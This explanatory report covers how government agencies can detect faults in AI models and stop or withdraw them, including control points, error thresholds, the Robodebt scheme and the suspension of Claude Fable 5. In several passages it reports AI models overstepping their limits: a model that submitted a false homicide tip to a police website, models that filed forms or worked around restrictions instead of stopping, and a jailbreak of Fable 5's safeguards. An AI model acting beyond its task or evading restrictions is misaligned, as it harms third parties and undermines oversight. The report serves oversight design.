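# Designing government AI deployments so a misbehaving model can be withdrawn quickly

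## What it means to withdraw an AI model from government use

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to summarise documents, write software, answer questions from the public and help decide claims. A model is a program that its developer has trained on large amounts of data. Many newer models are large language models, which take in and produce text and can also operate other software if connected to it. Agencies often buy access to models from companies rather than building them, sometimes through two or three other companies, so a public service can depend on a model that the agency doesn't own or hold a copy of.

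Withdrawal means ending an agency's use of a model, whatever replaces it. It became a practical matter in 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended and the president ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

### How much government work involves AI

The best public count of AI uses in the US federal government is the inventory that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, compiles from agencies' own reports. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the latest edition, last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning roughly that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank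 Brookings, reports that the number of uses grew 69% over the previous year. Government Executive reports 105% growth because it starts from a lower count for 2024.

The total is a poor guide to how much agencies depend on AI. Many entries are plans or trials, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's file, counts only 1,040 uses as deployed. The total also misses many uses, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to the inventory, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in bulk instead of use by use.

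That leaves out some of the heaviest use. More than three quarters of the major civilian and military departments had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to an OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 2 million users in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

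### From the developer to the citizen

The chain of suppliers behind a government AI tool can be long. One tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) depended on three companies. The department's cybersecurity centre used the tool, made by Andesite AI, to review possible incidents. It ran on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which it reached through Bedrock, a service of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to an inventory entry quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

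The developer trains the model, decides which versions exist and writes the policy on permitted uses. The cloud host runs the model on its servers and can refuse connections. The integrator, the company that builds a product around the model (Andesite here), chooses which model the product calls and what data and tools it can reach. The agency decides who may log in, which cases go to the model and what happens to its output. The official at the end of the chain can, in principle, disregard that output. A citizen whose case passes through the chain controls none of it and may not know that a model was used, but can appeal if the agency provides for it.

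A control point is a place in this chain where someone can cut off access to the model. The developer, the host, the integrator and the agency may each have one, and cutting access at any of them removes the model for everyone further down that branch. But an agency can use its own control point only if it knows the model is there, and sometimes it gets a model it never asked for. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot GSA's requirements had not mentioned. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which the inventory gives that information, though most inventory entries give no details about who developed the system.

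### Over the internet or on the agency's own network

When an agency uses a model over the internet, its requests go to servers that a company runs, and the supplier can change how the model responds. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude when the model's safeguards unintentionally interrupted its work by refusing some prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. A supplier can also switch off a dangerous model for all its customers at once, or switch off a sound one against an agency's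 wishes.

When a model runs on an agency's own or classified network, the government or an approved contractor controls the machines, and the developer loses control of the model. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described one such arrangement, in which Claude ran inside a highly secured system from the data company Palantir, hosted by AWS. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once the military has deployed it in a national security system. Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses the model, and its usage policy there is a contract term that it has no technical means of enforcing. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Updates also need approval from the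 government and the cloud provider, according to an Anthropic executive's filing quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how developers could restrict a model after release, from blocking particular users to shutting it down completely. The proposal covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream, keeps control of access. On a closed government network, the developer doesn't have that control. The agency is therefore protected from a sudden cut-off by its supplier, but it has to notice faults and stop the model itself, because the developer can do neither.

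### A benefits agency as an example

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day. For 6,000 of them, an AI model reads the form and the evidence, drafts an award or a refusal, and passes the draft to a caseworker, who signs it. Staff prepare the other 4,000 decisions themselves. The model runs on a cloud company's servers, and an integrator built the claims application that calls it.

The agency is invented, but real agencies use AI for similar work. Brookings counted 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, 52% of the agency's total. According to GAO, VA has acquired language software to analyse benefits claims.

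### Why an agency might want a model gone

The most obvious reason to withdraw a model is that it makes mistakes. An update may make it worse at some task, or the cases it handles may change until they no longer resemble its training data. GAO calls a decline in reliability over time "model drift." At the benefits agency, the model might misread a new payslip format and draft refusals for people who qualify.

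A model may also be too easy to misuse, because it does what its users ask even when the request is harmful. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises the number of requests customers may send per hour, and some customers use the extra capacity to run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit, except for safety-critical customers it has approved in advance. It does not withdraw the model, and a restriction like this is probably enough in many cases of misuse.

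Compromise means deliberate tampering with a model, its data, its tools or its access credentials. Someone might steal the key the claims application uses to connect to the model, or secretly alter the rulebook the model consults. In both cases, there could be nothing wrong with the model itself.

A model may also act outside its instructions, for example by closing claims when its task was to draft decisions on them. Language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The damage depends largely on what the model has access to. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the military's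 Claude as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It was not connected to anything that could set off a weapon.

An agency will often not know at first what is causing a problem, because a bad update and a forged rulebook lead to similar wrongful refusals. The remedy still depends on the cause, because going back to last month's version may fix a bad update but won't fix a forged rulebook.

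A policy or contract dispute can also end an agency's use of a model that works well. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in February 2026 the President ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later held the government's broad measures against Anthropic unlawful. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

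The people who removed Claude had to close accounts, trace dependencies and fill gaps, much as they would have after a real fault. The episode is therefore good evidence about how withdrawal works, though it doesn't suggest that the model misbehaved. The difference from an emergency is that agencies got six months to phase Claude out, which is longer than anyone would want to run a compromised model.

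### Words for the parts of a withdrawal

People use "removing" or "switching off" a model to mean several different acts. This section distinguishes them because an agency can complete one without having started the next.

- Withdrawal is the whole process. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, ended its use of Claude shortly after the President's announcement. It was still trying the tool out and expected no effect on its functions, FedScoop reported, so this was about as easy as withdrawal gets.
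- Disabling makes a model unreachable for its users and programs, and is the first step. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff that it was "disabling enterprise Claude" and would preserve their user history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.
- Removal is finding and taking out every copy of a product, and every dependency on it, across an organisation and its contractors. A search of the public inventories would have missed the Treasury, whose disclosure does not mention Claude at all, although FedScoop learned that roughly 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products.
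- Rollback returns to an earlier version of the same model or system. The benefits agency would do this if it went back to the version that could still read payslips.
- Substitution puts a different model, usually another company's, in the place of the one withdrawn. Those Treasury engineers moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.
- Fallback runs the service without any such model, by staff, by fixed rules or in a reduced form. The benefits agency might have caseworkers prepare all urgent claims by hand and let the rest wait.

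### Three clocks

When an agency withdraws a faulty model, three periods matter, all starting at the first sign of the fault. The time to stop ends when the model is off, the time to restore ends when the service works normally again, and the time to repair ends when the agency has corrected the wrong decisions.

Stopping a model can be quick. Even swapping one model for another on the Pentagon's classified network takes only minutes, according to a source close to Palantir cited by Scientific American, though Palantir has some interest in the swap looking easy. Restoring service takes much longer, according to the same article, because staff must disconnect each integration and the replacement must pass security reviews before it touches a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Users also have to learn the new model's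 weaknesses, because at first they will be checking for the mistakes Claude made, and the new model will make different ones.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency notice strange refusals at nine on a Monday morning and the agency disables the model at one. The time to stop is four hours, which is good. But without the model, staff can prepare only 4,000 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 6,000 every working day. If a substitute is ready after three weeks, about 90,000 claims are waiting, and the service is not back to normal until someone has worked through them.

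Repair also has to cover decisions made before that Monday. If the fault came in with an update ten working days earlier, the model has prepared 60,000 decisions since then. Even if only one in a hundred is wrong, 600 people have a wrong decision, and the agency may have to search all 60,000 to find them. Assuming an eight-hour day, stopping the model in one hour instead of four would have prevented it from handling about 2,250 more claims, but it would not have helped those 600 people.

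## Deciding to stop: evidence, thresholds and authority

At the benefits agency, four hours passed between the first sign of a fault and anyone acting on it. Staff probably spent most of that time working out whether the refusals were bad enough to justify a stop, and whose decision it was. An agency can settle both questions before anything goes wrong.

An agency can set a trigger for stopping a model by deciding in advance what evidence will require a named official to stop it. A benefits agency, for example, might require the duty manager to disable its model within an hour if staff recheck 200 decisions in a day and find seven or more wrong. The manager doesn't have to know the cause or persuade anyone first.

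Agencies already collect plenty of evidence that doesn't oblige anyone to stop a model. A complaint is one person's objection to one decision, and the model keeps running while the agency answers it. Complaints also come late, because a claimant has to receive the refusal, understand it and decide to object. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, and an agency can file one with a supervisor, supplier or regulator without stopping anything. A performance target, such as getting 99% of decisions right, is a level the agency hopes to reach. If it gets 98.5% one month, managers will want to improve the model but will rarely switch it off. Any of these can feed a trigger once the agency attaches a number, a person and a deadline to it.

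### What the rules demand

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how US federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, which by default includes AI used to decide who gets a critical federal benefit, even if a caseworker signs the result. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue such a system when it isn't performing "at an appropriate level". They must also "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't meet a set of minimum practices, including testing before launch, ongoing monitoring and human review for people who object. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices.

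OMB doesn't define an appropriate level or set a time limit for stopping, so each agency has to write its own triggers. The rules on exceptions are much more precise. Only an agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) may waive a practice, and the CAIO can't delegate that power. The CAIO must find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB must be told of the waiver within 30 days, the CAIO must certify it again every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The rules therefore identify who may keep a non-compliant system running more clearly than who must switch off a faulty one, for which OMB makes "agencies and their CAIOs" jointly responsible.

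The rule that agencies must comply or stop has survived a change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found it in both the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, to which Friedler contributed, and the Trump administration's replacement. But the rule has large gaps, because it doesn't cover national security systems and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't use it to force a stop.

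Under the European Union's AI Act, an agency needs less evidence before it has to act. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and the company that develops it and puts it on the market a provider. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the deployers' duties, requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system once it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk, broadly to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. "Withdraw" here means keeping a system off the market, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject, and "recall"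 covers systems that customers already have.

Neither duty applies yet. In a regulation signed on 8 July 2026, the European Union postponed both to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the late technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the delay.

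The American duty to stop depends mostly on whether an agency has followed the required practices, while the European duty depends mostly on whether the system looks dangerous. A benefits model could pass every American check and still start wrongly refusing people the following week. The agency's monitoring should detect this, but neither set of rules gives the duty manager a numerical threshold for acting on it.

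### How many errors should stop the model?

Suppose staff at the benefits agency redo a random sample of 200 of the model's 6,000 daily decisions. Normally 1% of decisions are wrong, so they find two errors on an average day and sometimes four or five by chance. Then a fault raises the error rate to 3%, and the average rises to six. The agency needs a threshold that the daily error count rarely reaches by chance but often reaches when there is a fault.

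When errors are rare and independent of each other, the chance of finding exactly $k$ of them on a day when the average is $m$ is roughly

$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of seven or more errors is 0.45% on a normal day, so an alarm set at seven sounds falsely about once in 220 working days. With the fault present, the chance is 39% a day, and the alarm takes about 2.5 days on average to sound. The fault adds 120 wrong decisions a day (2% of 6,000), so on average about 300 accumulate before the alarm sounds. In about one case in twelve, the alarm will not have sounded after five days, by which time the fault will have added 600 wrong decisions.

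The same calculation for other thresholds and sample sizes gives:

| Decisions rechecked a day | Alarm at | False alarm about once in | Average time to catch the fault | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 errors | 19 days | 1.4 days | 170 |
| 200 | 6 errors | 60 days | 1.8 days | 220 |
| 200 | 7 errors | 220 days | 2.5 days | 300 |
| 200 | 8 errors | 910 days | 3.9 days | 470 |
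| 400 | 11 errors | 350 days | 1.5 days | 180 |
| 1,000 | 20 errors | 290 days | 1.0 day | 120 |

Lowering the threshold from seven errors to five saves about 130 people from a wrong decision each time there is a real fault, but it also gives the agency a false alarm roughly every month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often real faults occur. If there is one a year, about half the alarms are real at a threshold of seven, but only about one in fourteen at five. A duty manager who has dealt with a dozen false alarms will probably be slower to act on the next alarm.

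A larger sample improves both figures but needs more staff. If one caseworker can recheck 20 decisions a day, the agency needs ten caseworkers to recheck a sample of 200 in a day, and fifty for a sample of 1,000.

The agency can get most of the benefit with less checking. It can keep the daily sample at 200 and treat five errors as a warning. After a warning, staff recheck another 400 decisions the same day, and the agency stops the model only if they find eight or more errors in that second batch. False stops then happen about once in 370 days, and the agency catches the fault in about 1.5 days. This is as good as rechecking 400 decisions every day, and the extra work comes up only about once a month while the model has no fault.

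Small faults are harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, an alarm set at seven errors takes about 30 working days to sound, and by then the agency has made roughly 900 extra wrong decisions. That is three times as many as for the fault in the table, although this fault is only a quarter of the size. To catch faults like this, an agency has to add up its errors over weeks, or sample more heavily where mistakes do the most harm, for example among refusals.

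All these figures are reliable only if the people rechecking are right. If they can see the model's draft, some will accept its mistakes, and the error count will be too low. The method also detects only changes in the error rate, so a fault present from the first day is part of the normal rate and will not trigger an alarm.

### Stopping on suspicion

Even a well-designed alarm gives the agency only a suspicion that something is wrong, but there is a simple argument for stopping the model before investigating. A real fault would go on harming people during the investigation, while stopping the model causes little disruption, and the agency can switch it back on if the alarm was false.

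Harm continues during an inquiry, but how much this matters depends on how long the inquiry takes, and rechecking a second batch of decisions can take less than a day. Stopping the model ends the harm only if the model is the cause. If someone has forged the rulebook, the caseworkers who take over will read the same forged rules.

The claim that stopping does little harm is much harder to defend for a benefits agency. Suppose the model handles 6,000 claims a day, drafting awards for four in five and refusals for the rest, and the fault consists of wrongful refusals that each take 60 days to put right. If each day of running with the fault produces 120 wrongful refusals, claimants go a total of 7,200 days without money. A day with the model off delays payment by at least a day for about 4,800 people who are owed it. If the agency is certain of the fault, it should stop. If the alarm is as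 likely to be false as real, the expected harm from continuing falls to 3,600 days, and stopping does more harm than waiting. This comparison understates the harm of stopping, because a lost day leaves a backlog of 6,000 claims, which an agency with spare capacity for 1,000 claims a day needs six working days to clear.

These numbers are invented, and a worse fault would easily reverse the result. Stopping only part of what the model does seems a better option. If the agency keeps paying the awards and holds back the refusals, the people the model has wrongly refused lose nothing by the pause, and those it has correctly refused wait a little longer for their decision. This does applicants so little harm that a fairly weak suspicion would be enough to justify it. It wouldn't help with a fault that produced wrongful awards, and staff would have to work through 1,200 held refusals a day.

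How reversible the decision is depends on whom it affects. The agency can restart the model the same afternoon if it has kept the accounts and settings. A claimant who missed the rent because of a false alarm or a wrongful refusal may not be able to undo the consequences. After a stop, people can also go on disputing whether the evidence was good enough, as they did over Claude Fable 5.

The case for stopping a model on suspicion is strongest where the public loses little while the system is off. If an agency uses a model to find overpayments and demand the money back, pausing it for a month mainly delays some revenue, so a low threshold makes sense. For a model that pays people or sends out ambulances, the agency needs either stronger evidence or a good substitute before it shuts the system off completely.

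### Acts that should never happen

Some acts are unacceptable even once, so an error rate is the wrong measure for a model that can act by itself. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

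Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic on 7 October that Claude had submitted a false homicide tip to their website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covered other cases. In one, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. In most of the cases Anthropic described, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

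Anthropic called the impact minimal, and nothing reported so far contradicts that. The delay is more worrying. Anthropic built the model, ran the test and could read the logs, yet the company took most of the summer to find out and tell the police. An agency that rents a model through two other companies will usually see less. Rechecking a sample of decisions wouldn't catch the problem either, because a form sent to a stranger's website isn't among the decisions that staff sample.

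For acts like this, a single instance should be enough to stop the model. The agency can list the systems that the model may write to, have software compare every action with the list, and stop the model at the first action outside it. This works only if the model's actions are logged and software checks the logs continuously. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months, which helps an investigation but doesn't speed up detection.

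Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do so on the evidence of a few harmless cases because evaluations can be postponed. The Philadelphia police weren't using the model, so they had no contract to invoke and nothing to switch off. Their only protection was the spam filter.

### Who can stop a model

The official named in a trigger has to be available and willing to act when it goes off. OMB wants agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" judge and accept the risks of an AI use, and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the results of the service. Those people know the service best, but they also have the most to lose from a stop. A benefits manager who has to explain every backlog will be tempted to wait for one more day of data. OMB memo M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer to comment on the impact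 assessment before launch, but the official accepting the risk can go ahead despite the reviewer's comments.

A sensible arrangement is to have different people stop and restart the model. Someone on duty, probably quite junior, can disable it when the trigger goes off, with a promise that a false alarm won't count against them. A more senior official decides when to switch it back on. The Chief AI Officer is better suited to the second job, because an officer who oversees hundreds of uses is unlikely to be watching the right one when the trigger goes off. Article 26 has a similar requirement, that deployers give human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But authority to overrule the model on a single claim is different from authority to suspend it for everyone, so an agency should put the authority to suspend in writing.

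### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years after officials had good reason to think it was unlawful. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused unemployment claimants of fraud, both ran on fixed rules rather than modern AI models, but officials face the same decision about when to stop an AI model.

The Department of Human Services, which paid Australia's welfare benefits, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income recorded by the tax office. Where the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would be treated as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and would be given a debt they didn't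 owe. To disprove it, people often had to find payslips several years old.

The July 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that its method might not be consistent with the law. It also found that officials told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, early in 2015 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

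By late 2016 the Department of Human Services was sending out about 20,000 letters a week, and people were telling newspapers about debts they didn't owe. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, although an appeal could have produced a published ruling on the whole method, and it kept using the method on other people. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, nearly five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

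Several things kept the scheme going. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law behind it, which made it easy for each to treat the problem as the other's. Officials treated public criticism largely as a problem with the letters and website. No document that reached them, whether a complaint, a tribunal ruling or a draft legal opinion, required any particular person to stop the scheme.

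Robodebt's design was faulty from the start, so an alarm based on error rates wouldn't have helped. Staff who rechecked the debts against the scheme's own rules would have found the sums correct. The trigger would have had to refer to the law. For example, the agency could have been required to suspend the method whenever a tribunal ruled against it and the agency chose not to appeal, or whenever a lawyer advised in writing, even in draft, that it might be unlawful. The tribunal rule would have stopped Robodebt within weeks of Carney's ruling, and the legal advice rule would have kept it from starting until somebody had settled the doubt.

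Stopping early would also have cost the public unusually little, because people keep their money while a debt scheme is paused and the government can still collect any genuine debts later. Some of the harm from continuing was irreversible. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. When it approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, almost six years after the stop, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

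## Switching a model off

Disabling a model is the first step in withdrawing it. This cuts off access for users and programs without deleting anything. A model can be disabled at several control points, which differ in who can use them and what else stops working.

### The control points

The speeds in this table are rough, and they count from the moment someone decides to act.

| Control point | Who can act | How fast | What it can single out | What it misses |
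|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | Minutes to hours | One model or one customer | Copies on closed networks |
| Cloud host | The host | Minutes to hours | One model or one customer | The same model on other hosts |
| Agency gateway | The agency's technical staff | Minutes | One model, application or group of users | Tools that bypass the gateway |
| Accounts and program keys | Whoever issued them | Minutes | One person or one program | Other accounts and keys |
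| Network | The agency's network staff | Minutes to hours | One internet address | Calls from a supplier's own servers |
| Stored weights | Whoever runs the machines | Minutes | One copy of the model | Other copies and backups |

Many customers reach a model through a cloud host and never connect to the developer, so the host is a separate point where access can be cut off. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The model was also on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and AWS itself offered two ways to reach it (AWS, 2026). An agency that buys one model through two routes has to close both to withdraw it.

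An integrator can drop a model from its own product. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot lets users choose among several models, and on 12 June GitHub suspended Fable 5 there while leaving the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026). Business customers could also control access themselves, because Fable 5 was off by default until an organisation's administrator turned it on.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had already removed Fable 5 from its own staff's Copilot menu because Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days and Microsoft's internal standard allowed no retention. Customers could still use the model. The news came out on 10 June, a day after the launch, so a large organisation can evidently drop a model quickly from a menu it controls.

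A gateway gives an agency similar control over every application that reaches models through it. Without one, the agency has to control access through accounts and keys. A program key is a secret code that software sends with each request to show which customer is calling. Staff can stop one application without affecting the rest if each has its own key, but cancelling a shared key stops every application that uses it. At the benefits agency, the integrator may well hold the key, in which case the duty manager can't cancel it and has to telephone the integrator.

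An agency can block a model's address on its own network without anyone else's help, but this can block other models too. Programs reached Fable 5 and Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 at the same internet address, with the model's name inside an encrypted request, so a simple block would have cut off both. A block also does not stop an integrator's servers from calling the model from outside the agency's network.

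A self-hosted model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that loads them and answers requests. The people who run the machine can stop the program within minutes, but the file stays on the disk, and anyone with access to it can start the model again. Investigators may need the file, so deleting it straight away is usually a mistake.

### What keeps running

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency sign each draft about four hours after the model writes it. The model produces 750 drafts an hour, so when the agency disables it at one o'clock, about 3,000 unsigned drafts are waiting. Unless someone holds them, caseworkers will keep signing the model's refusals all afternoon.

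Software that sends claims to the model in batches will often keep retrying when it gets no answer. If the model comes back, the software may start processing the queued claims before anyone has decided that it should. Some systems also save money by storing earlier answers in a cache and reusing them. A public chatbot with a cache can keep giving out a wrong benefit rate after its model is switched off.

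Some software switches to another model when the first one fails. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advised customers to check their routing and fallback settings after the suspension, along with any alternative names that still pointed to the model. It also warned that a provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions failed and that new requests "quietly fell back" to another model. The report gives little detail, but a silent switch like this would be serious at a benefits agency, where a model that nobody had tested on claims could start drafting refusals.

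Agents need particular care because switching off the model may leave a job half done. An agent is a model combined with an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model chooses. AWS advertised Fable 5 as able to work for extended periods without intervention. Each new step needs another reply from the model, so an agent stops soon after its model does. If it was moving 500 claimants to a new payment schedule and stopped after 230, someone has to find out which claimants it had moved. Commands the agent has already issued will still run.

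An agency can also stop an agent by cancelling its permission to change the agency's records. This works even if the model is still running on somebody else's servers, because the agency controls its own database. It is probably the most dependable switch for an agency that rents its model.

### Stopping only part of it

A total shutdown is often more than the fault requires. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues developed "deployment corrections" in 2023, drawing on earlier work about safety controls for released models. They list four kinds of restriction short of a shutdown. They wrote for developers, but an agency can apply most of these restrictions at its own control points.

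- A user restriction blocks certain people or admits only an approved list. The benefits agency could leave the model on for ten experienced caseworkers and turn it off for everyone else.
- A frequency limit caps how much the model does. A cap of 200 drafts a day would let ten caseworkers recheck every one. The model would then save little work, but the agency could study the fault safely.
- A capability restriction takes away something the model can do, for example by filtering its outputs or by stopping it from carrying out tasks on its own.
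- A use restriction keeps the model away from certain work. The agency could let it summarise evidence but not draft refusals.

Shutdowns also vary in severity. A developer can take a model off the market, cut the power to the machines running it, destroy the model, or forbid its return until an independent reviewer approves.

Partial measures work only if the agency knows roughly where the fault is. If the model misreads one payslip format, the agency can send claims with that format to staff. If nobody can explain the strange refusals, the agency can only guess which claims to keep away from the model. Restrictions also have to hold against attackers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company whose model is giving out dangerous information considers keeping it on for approved customers, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers'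 accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that some restrictions start automatically where failures spread quickly, and that people decide when to apply others. A frequency limit or a hold on refusals seems suitable to automate, because a false alarm would do little harm. A person should probably make the decision to shut off a whole benefits service.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

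Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details.

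The models remained available, and at 5:21 pm Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

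The order didn't mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect at once, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. A supplier can restrict some users only if it can tell them apart from the rest, and Anthropic had never needed to know its customers' citizenship.

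Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its notice at 9:26 pm. The software developer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm and set up a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm the script received an error stating that Fable 5 was not available and advising the user to switch to Opus 4.8 (Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A person could follow that advice, but a program not written to handle the error would have failed.

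Willison's access therefore ended four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and 69 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension. An agency that disables a model should run a test like this instead of trusting a status page. The log would also show when access ended, a record Greenberg Traurig advises customers to keep.

It took four hours and 38 minutes to carry out the order, but the full shutdown took about a day, counted from Amazon's call. Much of that day was spent arguing about whether the fault was serious.

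#### The dispute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fuller account from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Officials also told Axios that they treated Mythos differently because no other model on the market was as capable.

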